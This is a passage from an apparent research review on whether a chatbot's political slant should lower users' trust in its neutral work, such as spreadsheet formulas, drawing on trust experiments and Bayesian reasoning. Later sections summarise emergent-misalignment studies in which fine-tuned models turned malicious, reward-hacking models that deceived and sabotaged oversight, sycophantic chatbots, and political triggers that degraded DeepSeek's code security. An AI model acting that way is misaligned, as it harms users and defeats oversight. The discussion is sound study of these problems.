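When people do use a slanted AI, they often follow it. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, gave 705 Americans chatbots for checking political news headlines. Each chatbot searched only left-leaning or right-leaning news sites and was instructed to express the matching outlook. Participants weren't told that the chatbots were partisan, but they saw lists of the outlets, such as *Mother Jones* for the left-leaning chatbot and Breitbart for the right-leaning one, and coloured badges marked each source's politics.

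Participants rated their trust in a headline, asked a chatbot about it at least once, and rated the headline again. Both chatbots raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the user's. The chatbot's politics made a difference only for true headlines that were politically distant from the user, where an opposed chatbot raised trust less than a moderate one did.

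Fact-checking is somewhat like a neutral task, because the headlines were true or false regardless of politics. If people mostly believe an opposed chatbot about political news, they are unlikely to reject its arithmetic in large numbers. But the headline ratings may understate distrust. In the second study, participants chose which chatbot to use, whereas in the first everyone had to use both in turn. People who distrusted an opposed chatbot could therefore avoid it in the second study, and those who did use it may have been more trusting. The replies also usually cited at least three sources, which users could trust instead of the chatbot, whereas a formula would come without news sources to support it.

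Participants also followed the chatbots' wrong or inconclusive answers, much as the students in Jones and colleagues' study adopted bad advice on physics and logic.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who talked with a politically biased model shifted their opinions and budget allocations towards its side, whatever party they had supported beforehand. An opposing slant therefore doesn't stop people from taking an AI seriously, even on political questions, where caution makes most sense.

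*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People with partisan assistants put in more effort and made better judgments than people with neutral ones, and they gained most when the assistant's leaning opposed their own. Yet participants trusted the partisan assistants less, giving them too little credit and the neutral ones too much.

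An opposed assistant may improve judgments by provoking people to check its claims. This would matter less for the bookkeeper, since arguing doesn't improve a correct formula. The finding about credit applies better to that case. Participants misjudged how much each assistant had helped them, and they erred in the direction expected from spillover. However, a political slant can easily affect help with evaluating information, so some wariness of the partisan assistants was reasonable.

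These results suggest that a drop in reported trust may not mean an equal drop in use. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how trust relates to reliance. It grouped interactions with an AI by the user's last reported trust, then measured how often users in each group rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. In groups with higher trust, users rejected good advice less often (correlations between −0.74 and −0.90, depending on the task) and accepted bad advice more often (correlations between 0.50 and 0.78).

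Those correlations are between group averages, which remove most individual differences, so one user's trust predicts her own behaviour much less well. People rejected most good advice when their trust was below 5 out of 10, and accepted most bad advice when it was 9 or 10. A small loss of trust may therefore change little for a user who starts at 7, but could matter for one who starts just above 5. It might even improve the decisions of someone who starts at 10.

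### Keeping an adviser for new work

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, came closest to asking whether an AI's values affect whether people choose it for other tasks. They measured the personal values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed each person three AI advisers responding to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. One adviser recommended the choice that suited the person's values, for reasons that also suited them. Another recommended the same choice for reasons that appealed to the competing value. The third recommended the opposite choice for reasons that suited the person's values.

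When participants said which adviser they would ask about a similar dilemma, 40% of their choices went to the adviser whose reasons fit their values but whose recommendation was the opposite of theirs. The adviser that matched them on both got 31%, and the one that shared only their recommendation got 29%. Many participants seem to have preferred being challenged to being told they were right, as long as the challenge came from values they held.

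Park and colleagues then described new tasks, including answering a hostile comment, making an apology, dividing a charitable donation and screening job candidates. Participants said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. For a separate set of messages from friends, they said whether they would let an adviser draft the replies.

For these new tasks, participants no longer showed a reliable preference for any of the three advisers. Among people who would consult one, for example, the fully matching adviser led the one that shared only the recommendation by 7.7 percentage points (confidence interval −1.6 to 17.0). With 121 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference.

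Participants became less willing to use any AI as it gained more control. They refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about which to consult, 27% of choices about drafting and 38% of choices about letting an AI act. The rise from 12% to 38% is fairly convincing because the consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks. The drafting questions used different tasks, so the 27% figure is harder to compare.

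That rise shows that people are cautious about handing over decisions, but it isn't evidence of spillover. Every participant had seen the same kinds of adviser, so the refusals can't show how much slant contributed. A group that had only ever asked an AI for recipes might have refused just as often. One hint that values play a part is that the people who ranked the competing values furthest apart refused help with drafting in 41% of cases, against 16% among those with the weakest preferences. But they may have minded more about who spoke for them, whatever the AI's own values were.

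Every adviser in this experiment agreed with the user on either the choice or the reasons for it, so none opposed the user in the way a chatbot can seem to oppose someone with different politics. The new tasks were also hypothetical, and most depended on values. Participants weren't asked about tasks like payroll, which an adviser that handles apologies well might do badly.

### How large a neutral test would have to be

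Marks and colleagues' puzzle with invented shapes is a neutral task that researchers could use with AI advisers. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) adapts it to text, replacing the shapes with arbitrary sentence patterns called "Merlin" and keeping the four sources with different politics and accuracy. Its participants were language models, which favoured politically similar sources on the sentence task. This result isn't evidence about how people treat language models.

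A version with human participants would need many more people than most of these experiments had. Suppose 50% of people using an even-handed chatbot accept a formula without checking it, compared with 48% of those using a slanted one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with one decision per person, researchers would need almost 10,000 people in each group. With 500 in each group, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 percentage points or more. Asking each person to make 20 or 30 decisions would reduce the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because some people accept nearly everything and others nearly nothing.

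If an experiment of ordinary size found no significant effect, a small effect could still exist. The experiment could rule out a large effect, which would be useful to know.

### Direction and likely size

| Experiment | People | What differed | Outcome | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 | Warning that ChatGPT favours the other party, or no warning | General trust in chatbots | 0.10 standard deviations lower | Neutral task, behaviour |
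| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* | 1,983 | Chatbot's party, and whether it agreed | Trust in AI | 0.495 lower for an own-side chatbot that disagreed than for one that agreed | Even-handed chatbot, neutral task, behaviour |
| Eder and colleagues | 1,000 | Assistant for or against the user's opinion | Rated competence | 0.19 standard deviations higher per standard deviation of agreement | Even-handed assistant, neutral task, behaviour |
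| Cheng and colleagues | 804 and 800 | AI that sided with the user or against them | Performance trust | 6% and 8% higher when it sided with them | Political slant, neutral task, behaviour |
| Messer | 513 | Perceived match with the user's politics | Phone access, use in loan approval | Higher with a perceived match | Neutral task with known accuracy |
| *Artificial Ideologies* | 483 and 636 | Like-minded or neutral AI | Willingness to let it decide, zoning vote | More willing with a like-minded AI; its advice moved liberals only | Opposed AI, neutral task |
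| Liu and Moore | 804 | Finding that suited the reader's politics or didn't | Trust, support for an investigation | Higher when it suited them | Neutral task, behaviour |
| *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* | 2,500 | Partisan or neutral assistants | Quality of judgments, trust | Better judgments, lower trust | Task that slant can't affect |
| He and colleagues | 705 | Left-leaning or right-leaning fact-checker | Change in trust in headlines | Little difference between shared and opposed | Neutral task, option of using no chatbot |
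| Park and colleagues | 121 | Advisers that shared the user's choice, reasons or both | Adviser chosen for new tasks | No reliable preference; refusals rose from 12% to 38% with autonomy | Opposed adviser, neutral task, real use |

Most of the experiments that measured trust found that users trusted an AI less when it disagreed with them or seemed to favour the other side. An opposing slant therefore probably makes people rely on an AI slightly less for neutral tasks. The evidence that a shared slant increases reliance is weaker, because the two comparisons of a like-minded AI with a neutral or moderate one gave different results.

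The effect on reliance can only be estimated roughly. If people's estimates of an AI's accuracy have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the loss of 0.10 standard deviations that DiGiuseppe and Robison found would be 2 points. Based on Biswas and colleagues' estimates of how such beliefs affect delegation, a 2-point loss would lower the share of questions people hand to an AI by about one percentage point. The gap of up to 13 points in rated skill that Marks and colleagues found would lower it by up to about seven.

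Someone who thinks a chatbot is biased against her politics would most plausibly accept its help with neutral work one to three percentage points less often. The drop would be closer to zero for a bookkeeper who can try a formula on three rows, and could approach seven points for a new user who has just had several hostile exchanges with the chatbot and can't check its work. These estimates assume that slant affects reliance only through beliefs about accuracy. The real effect could be several times larger if users who see the chatbot as dishonest stop using it without changing their view of its skill, as some employers did with the job candidate in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

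## When is it rational to trust a slanted source less on unrelated matters?

If a chatbot gives a bookkeeper a slanted answer about rent control, she has reason to trust its invoice formulas less only if some common cause makes both slanted answers and faulty formulas more likely. Careless training could be such a cause, and so could a company's willingness to distort what its product tells people. Without a common cause, she should judge the formulas as if she had never asked about rent control.

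### A careful or a careless company

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the bookkeeper believes that AI companies are either careful or careless. A careful company's chatbot writes 95% of formulas correctly and slants 10% of its answers to questions like the one about rent control, while a careless company's chatbot writes 85% of formulas correctly and slants 40% of those answers. She thinks there is an 80% chance that her chatbot comes from a careful company, so she expects 93% of its formulas to work (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 85).

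Now she gets a slanted answer. Of 100 users in her position, 80 have chatbots from careful companies, and 8 of those 80 will see a slanted answer. So will 8 of the 20 whose chatbots come from careless companies. Half of the users who see a slanted answer therefore have a careful company's chatbot, so her confidence that she has one should fall from 80% to 50%. The share of formulas she expects to work should then fall from 93% to 90%, which is a rational spillover.

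She then tests 20 formulas, and 19 work. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time gets exactly 19 out of 20 about 38% of the time, while one that is right 85% of the time does so about 14% of the time. Her result makes it more likely that the company is careful, and the accuracy she expects from the chatbot rises back to about 92%.

| What she has seen | Chance that the company is careful | Formulas she should expect to work |
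|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 93.0% |
| One slanted answer | 50% | 90.0% |
| One slanted answer, then 19 of 20 formulas correct | 73% | 92.3% |
| One even-handed answer | 86% | 93.6% |
| 95 of 100 formulas correct | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| 95 of 100 formulas correct, then one slanted answer | 99.4% | 94.9% |

The last two rows are for someone who has used the chatbot for months and knows which formulas worked. The difference between them is only about a twentieth of a percentage point, though rounding makes it look larger. A slanted answer should affect a new user's trust but hardly change an experienced user's.

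It is rational for a user to trust a company's formulas less after a slanted answer only if careless companies give slanted answers more often than careful ones and also write worse formulas. If both kinds of company gave slanted answers equally often, she couldn't use a slanted answer to judge whether a company was careless. Even if she decided that it was, she would have no reason to doubt its formulas unless careless companies wrote worse ones.

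Under the model, she should also never expect fewer than 85% of the formulas to work, however many slanted answers she sees, because that is how well a careless company's chatbot does. A second slanted answer is weaker evidence than the first, because a chatbot that leans left on rent control will probably lean left on the minimum wage for the same reason. If the two answers were independent evidence, the second would lower her estimate from 90% to 87%, so the actual drop should be smaller.

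### When should a lower estimate change what she does?

Whether the bookkeeper should use the chatbot also depends on how accurate she is without it. The drop from 93% to 90% should change her choice only if her own accuracy lies between those figures. If she gets 85% of formulas right on her own, she should use the chatbot both before and after the slanted answer. If she gets 96% right, her only reason to use it, before or after, is to save time.

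The same reasoning applies to whether she should check the formulas. Suppose a faulty formula takes 100 minutes to fix. If she pastes formulas in unchecked, she loses an average of 7 minutes on each when 93% of them work and 10 minutes when 90% do. If a thorough check takes 8 minutes, she should start checking after the slanted answer and stop once 19 of 20 formulas have worked, when the average loss is back down to 7.7 minutes. She should check both before and after the slanted answer if a check takes 2 minutes, and at neither point if it takes half an hour.

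So a rational loss of trust will often make no difference to what a user does. An irrational loss can do harm, though, and so can too much trust. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors rejected 68% of an AI's correct diagnoses when their trust in it was low, compared with 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. These comparisons don't prove that trust caused the decisions, because a doctor may trust an AI less on cases where she already has a firm opinion.

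### Errors that users can't see

The bookkeeper regained most of her trust by testing formulas. Testing works if the common cause is carelessness, because a careless company makes mistakes as often in the answers she checks as in those she doesn't. It may not work if the cause is dishonesty.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, treat competence and alignment as separate grounds for trust. Competence means having the skills to do what users expect. Alignment means fitting the user's values and interests, and it covers roughly what Mayer and colleagues call integrity and benevolence. Users can judge both the assistant and the company that developed it on each. Although the paper comes from Google, which develops AI assistants itself, its example is of an assistant that is good at booking holidays but doesn't serve its user's interests. She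 may see it as a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, when its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for preferential treatment.

A slanted answer can therefore count against a company in two ways. If the company was trying to make an even-handed chatbot and failed, the slant is evidence against its competence. If the company wanted the slant, the answer is evidence that its aims differ from those of users who disagree with the slant, but its engineers may be very good, since steering a model's politics without damaging its other abilities might take some skill.

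Now suppose the bookkeeper's two kinds of company are honest and dishonest. Both kinds make chatbots that get 95% of answers right when she can check them. When she can't, the honest company's chatbot still gets 95% right, but the dishonest company's gets only 85% right, because the company has shaded some of the answers to suit itself. After the slanted answer, she thinks her chatbot is equally likely to come from either kind. Finding that 19 out of 20 formulas work doesn't change that estimate, because the result is now equally likely with either company's chatbot. She should expect 95% accuracy on the answers she can check, but only 90% on those she can't, however many formulas she tests.

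Nobody can check everything, which is a good argument for letting distrust of a slanted source spill over to unrelated matters. Manzini and colleagues point out that people may use assistants for high-risk tasks, such as managing their finances, without knowing enough to challenge the advice. Developers also know far more than users about what their systems are designed to optimise.

But the argument applies only to tasks where the company has something to gain. It has no motive to miscount invoices, but it might gain by recommending one accounting package over another or by playing down a problem with its own product. Neither matter is political, but on both the user has to rely on the company's motives. So a bookkeeper who suspects dishonesty has reason to be warier of the chatbot's software recommendations, but much less reason to be warier of its sums.

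### Evidence withheld for the user's own good

A company could also cause errors elsewhere by leaving out facts with good intentions. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi examines this possibility for science communication in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025). He uses "epistemic spillover" differently from Marks and colleagues, to mean the unintended effects on a person's other beliefs when someone withholds evidence to steer her towards the truth on one question.

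His example is a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green, and wants Peacock to believe it too. He doesn't tell her that Scarlett, Green's former wife, was seen leaving the house that evening, because he expects her to make too much of it. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder. But she also knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts, and that Wadsworth was running an insurance fraud. If Mustard had told her about the sighting, she would have worked out that Scarlett was part of the fraud. He couldn't foresee this because he didn't know what else Peacock knew.

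If a company trained its chatbot to leave out awkward findings about rent control, the chatbot could also leave them out when helping a bookkeeper who manages rental properties. She would be right to be cautious about its forecast of next year's income, which might depend on those findings. If she discovered the policy, she might reasonably wonder what else the chatbot leaves out. Joshi expects the discovery of such policies to erode trust in the institutions responsible. These concerns don't apply to a formula that adds up invoices, because missing facts about housing couldn't change the total.

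Joshi starts from the idea that rational belief depends on a person's total evidence, so the same fact can rightly move two people by different amounts or in opposite directions. A new user should react differently to a slanted answer than someone who has tested 100 of the AI's formulas, or someone who has read a leaked memo in which the company tells its engineers to favour one party, so an observer who sees only the reaction can't tell whether it is reasonable.

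### Slant depends on who is judging

In her calculation, the bookkeeper treats a slanted answer as an observed fact, like a formula that returns an error, but whether she sees slant depends partly on her own politics.

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show how much damage this can do. In their mathematical model, a person learns which sources to trust by comparing their reports with her own reasoning over many topics. She knows that her reasoning is unreliable, but she wrongly assumes that it isn't politically biased. Gentzkow and colleagues measure accuracy as the correlation between a source's reports and the truth, and bias as the correlation between its errors and the conservative position, which is positive for right-leaning sources and negative for left-leaning ones. In the simplest version of the model, she ends up believing that

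perceived accuracy = true accuracy + (her bias × source's bias) ÷ accuracy of her reasoning

If a person's reasoning isn't very accurate, a small bias in it causes a large error in her estimate of a source's accuracy. She knows that even an excellent source will agree with her unreliable judgments only loosely, so she takes a slightly better match as strong evidence that a source is accurate. But a source can also match her judgments better because it shares her bias.

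Take a conservative whose reasoning has an accuracy of 0.1 and a bias of only 0.05. The model gives these results for three sources:

| Source | True accuracy | Accuracy she perceives | True bias | Bias she perceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Even-handed | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Left-leaning | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.72 |

A conservative with a small bias trusts a right-leaning source more than an even-handed one, although the right-leaning source is less accurate. She sees the even-handed source as clearly left-leaning, while a liberal with an equally small bias would see it as clearly right-leaning. Gentzkow and colleagues also find that access to a wider range of sources doesn't always help. People who are unsure how good their own reasoning is may become overconfident in it, which could make them less inclined to use a chatbot for anything.

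The results hold when people think their own reasoning is unbiased, an assumption that may seem extreme, and also when they allow for a small bias in themselves. Gentzkow and colleagues add that someone who trusted no standard for judging sources could never learn which ones to trust.

The bookkeeper can judge formulas much more reliably because she can compare a total with the invoices, which have no political slant. Without bias on her side, the last term of the equation is zero and she perceives the chatbot's true accuracy. So her opinion of its formulas can be sound while her opinion of its politics is badly distorted, and spillover lets the distorted opinion affect the sound one. In the model, each source has a single accuracy for every topic. Someone who thought about chatbots that way would trust a chatbot's formulas exactly as much as its politics.

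Her own bias also weakens the case for the three-point drop. Suppose she wrongly sees slant in a third of the answers that are actually fair. She will then see slant in 40% of answers from a careful company's chatbot and 60% from a careless company's, so seeing slant is only one and a half times as likely with the careless company, instead of four times. If she allowed for her bias, one apparently slanted answer would lower the accuracy she expects of the chatbot from 93% to 92.3%. If she ignored it, she would still lower her estimate to 90%, and she would do so far more often than she should.

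### Slant that users expect

A chatbot can also slant its answers towards each user's own views. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that knows more than the user and is designed to value both accuracy and how well off she feels. It therefore tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe. Naive users in the model mistake this tilt for information, and their opinions become more polarised. Sophisticated users expect the tilt and filter it out, as Birnbaum and Stegner's students did with the bias of the seller's friend.

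Even the sophisticated users learn less, however, because the AI's advice responds less to the facts, and no correction can recover the lost detail. For example, if a chatbot says the evidence on rent control is mixed whether that evidence is evenly balanced or fairly one-sided, a user who knows this still can't tell which is true.

Egorov and Sonin's model concerns political advice, but people also hope for particular answers about neutral work. The bookkeeper, for example, would like to hear that the formula she wrote is correct. If her chatbot flatters her politics, that is some evidence that it will also approve her spreadsheet too readily. On this reasoning, a shared slant should lower her trust in the chatbot's neutral feedback, even though the slant is more likely to please her than make her wary.

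An experiment suggests that people cope with flattering advice better than experts expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and updating a probability. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they hadn't. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

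Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with a model in which users who expect flattery decode the advice, so the amount of flattery makes no difference. Flattery misleads people only when it exceeds what they are used to or when they don't expect it. Their data fit this account. People who used a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic converged less, though they didn't end up further apart than people who had no chat. People who used AI less than once a week also converged less. This model is more optimistic than Egorov and Sonin's, in which users who recognize the slant still lose information.

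Expectations matter for spillover too, as they did for the Trump supporters in Zhang's study of *Nature*. If the bookkeeper already believes that all the popular chatbots lean left, a left-leaning answer from hers gives her no reason to think it comes from a worse company than the others.

### Punishing disagreement without rewarding agreement

In several experiments, people trusted sources less for disagreeing with them but hardly more for agreeing. Bonomi argues that this is hard to reconcile with a simple Bayesian account. Before a reader knows a speaker's view on abortion, her trust in his argument about trade should be an average of the trust she would have if he agreed with her and if he didn't, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If learning that he disagrees would lower her trust, learning that he agrees must raise it.

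The rise can be much smaller than the fall, however. The average works out only if

gain from agreement ÷ loss from disagreement = chance of disagreement ÷ chance of agreement

The bookkeeper's calculation has the same form. She expects a slanted answer 16% of the time and an even-handed one the other 84%. A slanted answer lowers her estimate by 3 points, while an even-handed one raises it by less than 0.6. An experiment with a few hundred people might detect the drop but miss the rise, even if every participant reasoned perfectly.

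The same equation can be applied to Bonomi's results, assuming that support for the trade agreement changes in proportion to belief. After the argument for joining, disagreement about abortion reduced support by 12.8 points and agreement raised it by 2.4, which fits readers who expected the speaker to agree with them 84% of the time. After the argument against joining, disagreement reduced persuasion by 20.3 points and agreement increased it by 0.6, which implies an expectation of 97%. Even if the true gains were at the top of their margins of error, readers would need to have expected agreement about 65% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second.

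Pro-choice readers might have expected most speakers to agree with them, since about three-quarters of the participants were pro-choice. If pro-life readers expected speakers to hold the same mix of views as the participants, agreement should have surprised them more than disagreement, and the gain from agreement should have been nearly three times the loss from disagreement. After the argument for joining, they lost about 12 points and gained about 2. The groups were small, so these figures are imprecise, but the simple account works for both sides only if each side thought it was in the majority. Bonomi accepts that more complicated Bayesian models might fit.

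Doubts about competence can't fully explain another of Bonomi's results. Readers who saw the argument for joining paired with a view on abortion they rejected supported joining less than if they had read nothing. A reader who thinks an adviser is ignorant should at worst ignore him, leaving her view unchanged. In Bonomi's model, she should move away from his advice only if she thinks his interests conflict with hers more often than they match. That could make sense for a trade agreement, but the bookkeeper would have no reason to become less willing to use a standard spreadsheet function because a chatbot she dislikes recommended it, unless she thought the chatbot was trying to sabotage her accounts.

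On the common-cause account, if slant in a chatbot is a sign of careless training, a slant towards the user's views should lower her trust as much as a slant against them, and she should trust an even-handed chatbot more than either. But in the small 2025 experiment with chatbot screenshots, people trusted replies that confirmed their views about as much as they trusted moderate ones. This may be because people dislike opposition. They may also reason well but fail to notice slant in their own direction, as the conservative in Gentzkow and colleagues' model sees the right-leaning source as almost neutral.

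Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling users which answers a politically mixed panel had judged slanted. Users who treat slant as a sign of carelessness should then trust a chatbot less with their spreadsheets even if it shares their politics. Users who only dislike opposing views would trust that chatbot as much as before.

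## Does a model's slant predict errors in unrelated work?

The bookkeeper's drop from 93% to 90% used invented figures for careful and careless companies. To get real ones, researchers would need to score many models for political slant, test them on neutral tasks, and check whether the more slanted ones make more mistakes. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. The nearest evidence comes from studies of which models lean most, and from experiments that change one part of a model's behaviour and look for changes elsewhere.

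### Slant, size and accuracy

*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German voting-advice questionnaire to compare popular models' views with the positions of German parties. The models leaned towards left-wing parties, and the larger ones leaned further. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that models' judgments of how positively a sentence described a politician varied with the politician's political side, again more so in larger models.

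Larger models also tend to be better at neutral work, so a simple comparison across models might find that the more slanted ones make fewer mistakes. That would not show that slant improves accuracy, because size could explain both the slant and the accuracy. A fair test would compare models of similar size and age.

Training a model to be accurate may itself produce a slant. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, studied reward models, which score another model's answers during its training. They trained small open models in three sizes to score true statements high and false ones low, using four collections of facts about science, well-known people and everyday life. They then had these models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning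 statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, and the gap usually grew with model size.

Political content in the training facts can't easily explain the left-leaning result, because Fulay and colleagues found very little and removed it. Writing style may explain the result for one collection, but not for the other three. The result also doesn't show that left-wing views are truer. The reward models preferred right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty, and they may have learned something other than truth from the examples. But if the finding holds for larger systems, a company that worked hard on accuracy could still end up with a left-leaning chatbot, so a slanted answer would not be evidence of carelessness.

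A model's slant is also hard to reduce to a single score. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many of the models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some subjects cancelled out strongly conservative ones on others. A study that related accuracy to the overall score could class a model as balanced even if a user who asked only about housing would find it extreme.

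Psychologists have made this kind of comparison for their own field, which critics say produces less reliable findings because it is mostly liberal. *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* covers 194 articles whose results other researchers had tried to reproduce. Doctoral students and members of the American public, from across the political spectrum, rated how liberal or conservative each article's abstract was. The study found that liberal and conservative findings replicated about equally often, regardless of the raters' politics. Strongly slanted articles of either kind replicated slightly less often, though the evidence for this was modest. The strength of the original statistics predicted replication much more consistently.

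If chatbots were similar, the bookkeeper would learn nothing about the formulas from the direction of the slant, a little from a strong slant, and the most from testing them. The parallel is loose, though, because the psychologists' slant was in the same findings that others tried to reproduce. Even the weak link with strong slant may therefore be ordinary bias rather than a sign of poor work on neutral subjects.

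### From insecure code to malicious advice

Experiments that retrain a model give more direct evidence of a common cause. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

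Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. They asked each retrained model 44 questions, most of them unrelated to its training. One model trained on incorrect car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, and its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice in the same fields did not become malicious. Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones.

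To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after retraining. Some patterns had become much stronger, including one they called a "toxic persona" because it was associated with unpleasant characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models made such answers rarer. Apparently, a model learns from its original training text what sort of character gives bad advice, and further training on bad advice pushes it towards that character in general.

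A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, so that it no longer implied bad intentions. The 2026 paper itself reports that bad examples from four unrelated fields affected the same small part of a model's internal activity. Blocking that part during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

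This is the clearest case of one cause changing a model's conduct on many subjects. However, the experiments show faulty training examples leading to bad values, while the bookkeeper doubts a model's work because she dislikes the values in one of its answers. If faulty training examples often make models malicious, a malicious answer is still a reason to suspect faulty formulas. But Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical, so an unbalanced answer about rent control would not qualify. Their questions also tested for malice, not mistakes, so the results don't show whether the model trained on bad car advice had become worse at arithmetic.

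Accidental damage of this kind may also be less common than the experiments suggest. Most of the harmful examples came from AI models that researchers had instructed to give wrong answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably make them malicious, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same material did. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad malice. They also completely reversed the effect of the insecure code with 200 harmless examples.

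Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that even where the damage occurred, it varied considerably from question to question.

### Changing a model's politics

Political training also affects a model's answers on other topics, but the best evidence so far suggests that it changes opinions and barely affects arithmetic. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics. The answers were factually defensible but leaned left in one version and right in the other. Each version then shifted in the direction of its training on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Some answers, including endorsements of political violence, went far beyond anything in the training examples.

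Graham and colleagues also tested the retrained models on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and their accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. This comes closest to measuring whether a model's slant predicts errors in unrelated work, because it compares versions of the same model that differ in their politics, so size and age can't affect the result. It counts against the US government's claim that ideology makes AI less accurate, at least for simple mathematics. But the problems are easy for current models, so the test could miss damage to harder work.

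In the same study, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a model on material about food safety, and it became more likely to agree with users who expressed false beliefs about health. Learning an attitude to one subject had made the model less likely to correct mistakes about another. A user who wants to know whether her formula is right also needs the model to correct her mistakes, even though the formula has nothing to do with food.

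Developers can also change a model's politics on purpose. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable setting that rewards conservative arguments more and liberal ones less, or the reverse. Turning it up made three models more conservative, including on political subjects left out of the training. Their tendency to produce harmful answers stayed relatively stable, so a model's political lean can evidently change without a similar change in harmfulness.

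Older work measured accuracy on tasks closer to politics. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on news articles or Reddit posts that leaned left or right. They then taught each version to detect false political claims. The original model's accuracy was 88.8%, and the four politically trained versions scored between 86.0% and 88.6%, with the two right-leaning ones lowest. On hate speech detection, no version scored as much as one point below the original.

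Feng and colleagues did not run these tests on a version trained on politically neutral text, so some of the loss, which was at most 2.8 points, may come from the extra training or the quality of the sources rather than politics. Slant had a clearer effect on which claims each version got wrong. The left-leaning versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and missed more of it from outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while the right-leaning versions did the opposite. Combining the four versions raised accuracy to 90.9%, which suggests their errors partly cancelled out. A slant can therefore leave a model's average accuracy almost unchanged and still make it unreliable on one side's claims.

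Later work has also found uneven errors in newer models, but they don't always follow a left-right pattern. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested how models handled questions that contained false claims about German parties. Even when a GPT model had good knowledge of the facts, it rejected the false claim only 57% of the time for questions about the far-right AfD and 52% for those about the left-wing Die Linke. These were the two highest rates, so the model may have been more sensitive to false claims about parties at the extremes.

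*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that most audits record which positions a model endorses but don't test whether its ideological bias distorts its reasoning about verifiable claims. A user might take a chatbot's statement about the effect of a rent cap as a summary of the evidence when it partly reflects the model's bias.

### Code for a client in Tibet

One test did find that mentioning a political subject affected a technical task. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), describes 50 programming tasks, such as handling a database or encrypting data. The researchers added a phrase to the instructions saying whom the code was for, without changing the task. Some phrases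 were unremarkable, such as "for a financial institution", and others mentioned subjects sensitive for the Chinese government, including Taiwan, Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong.

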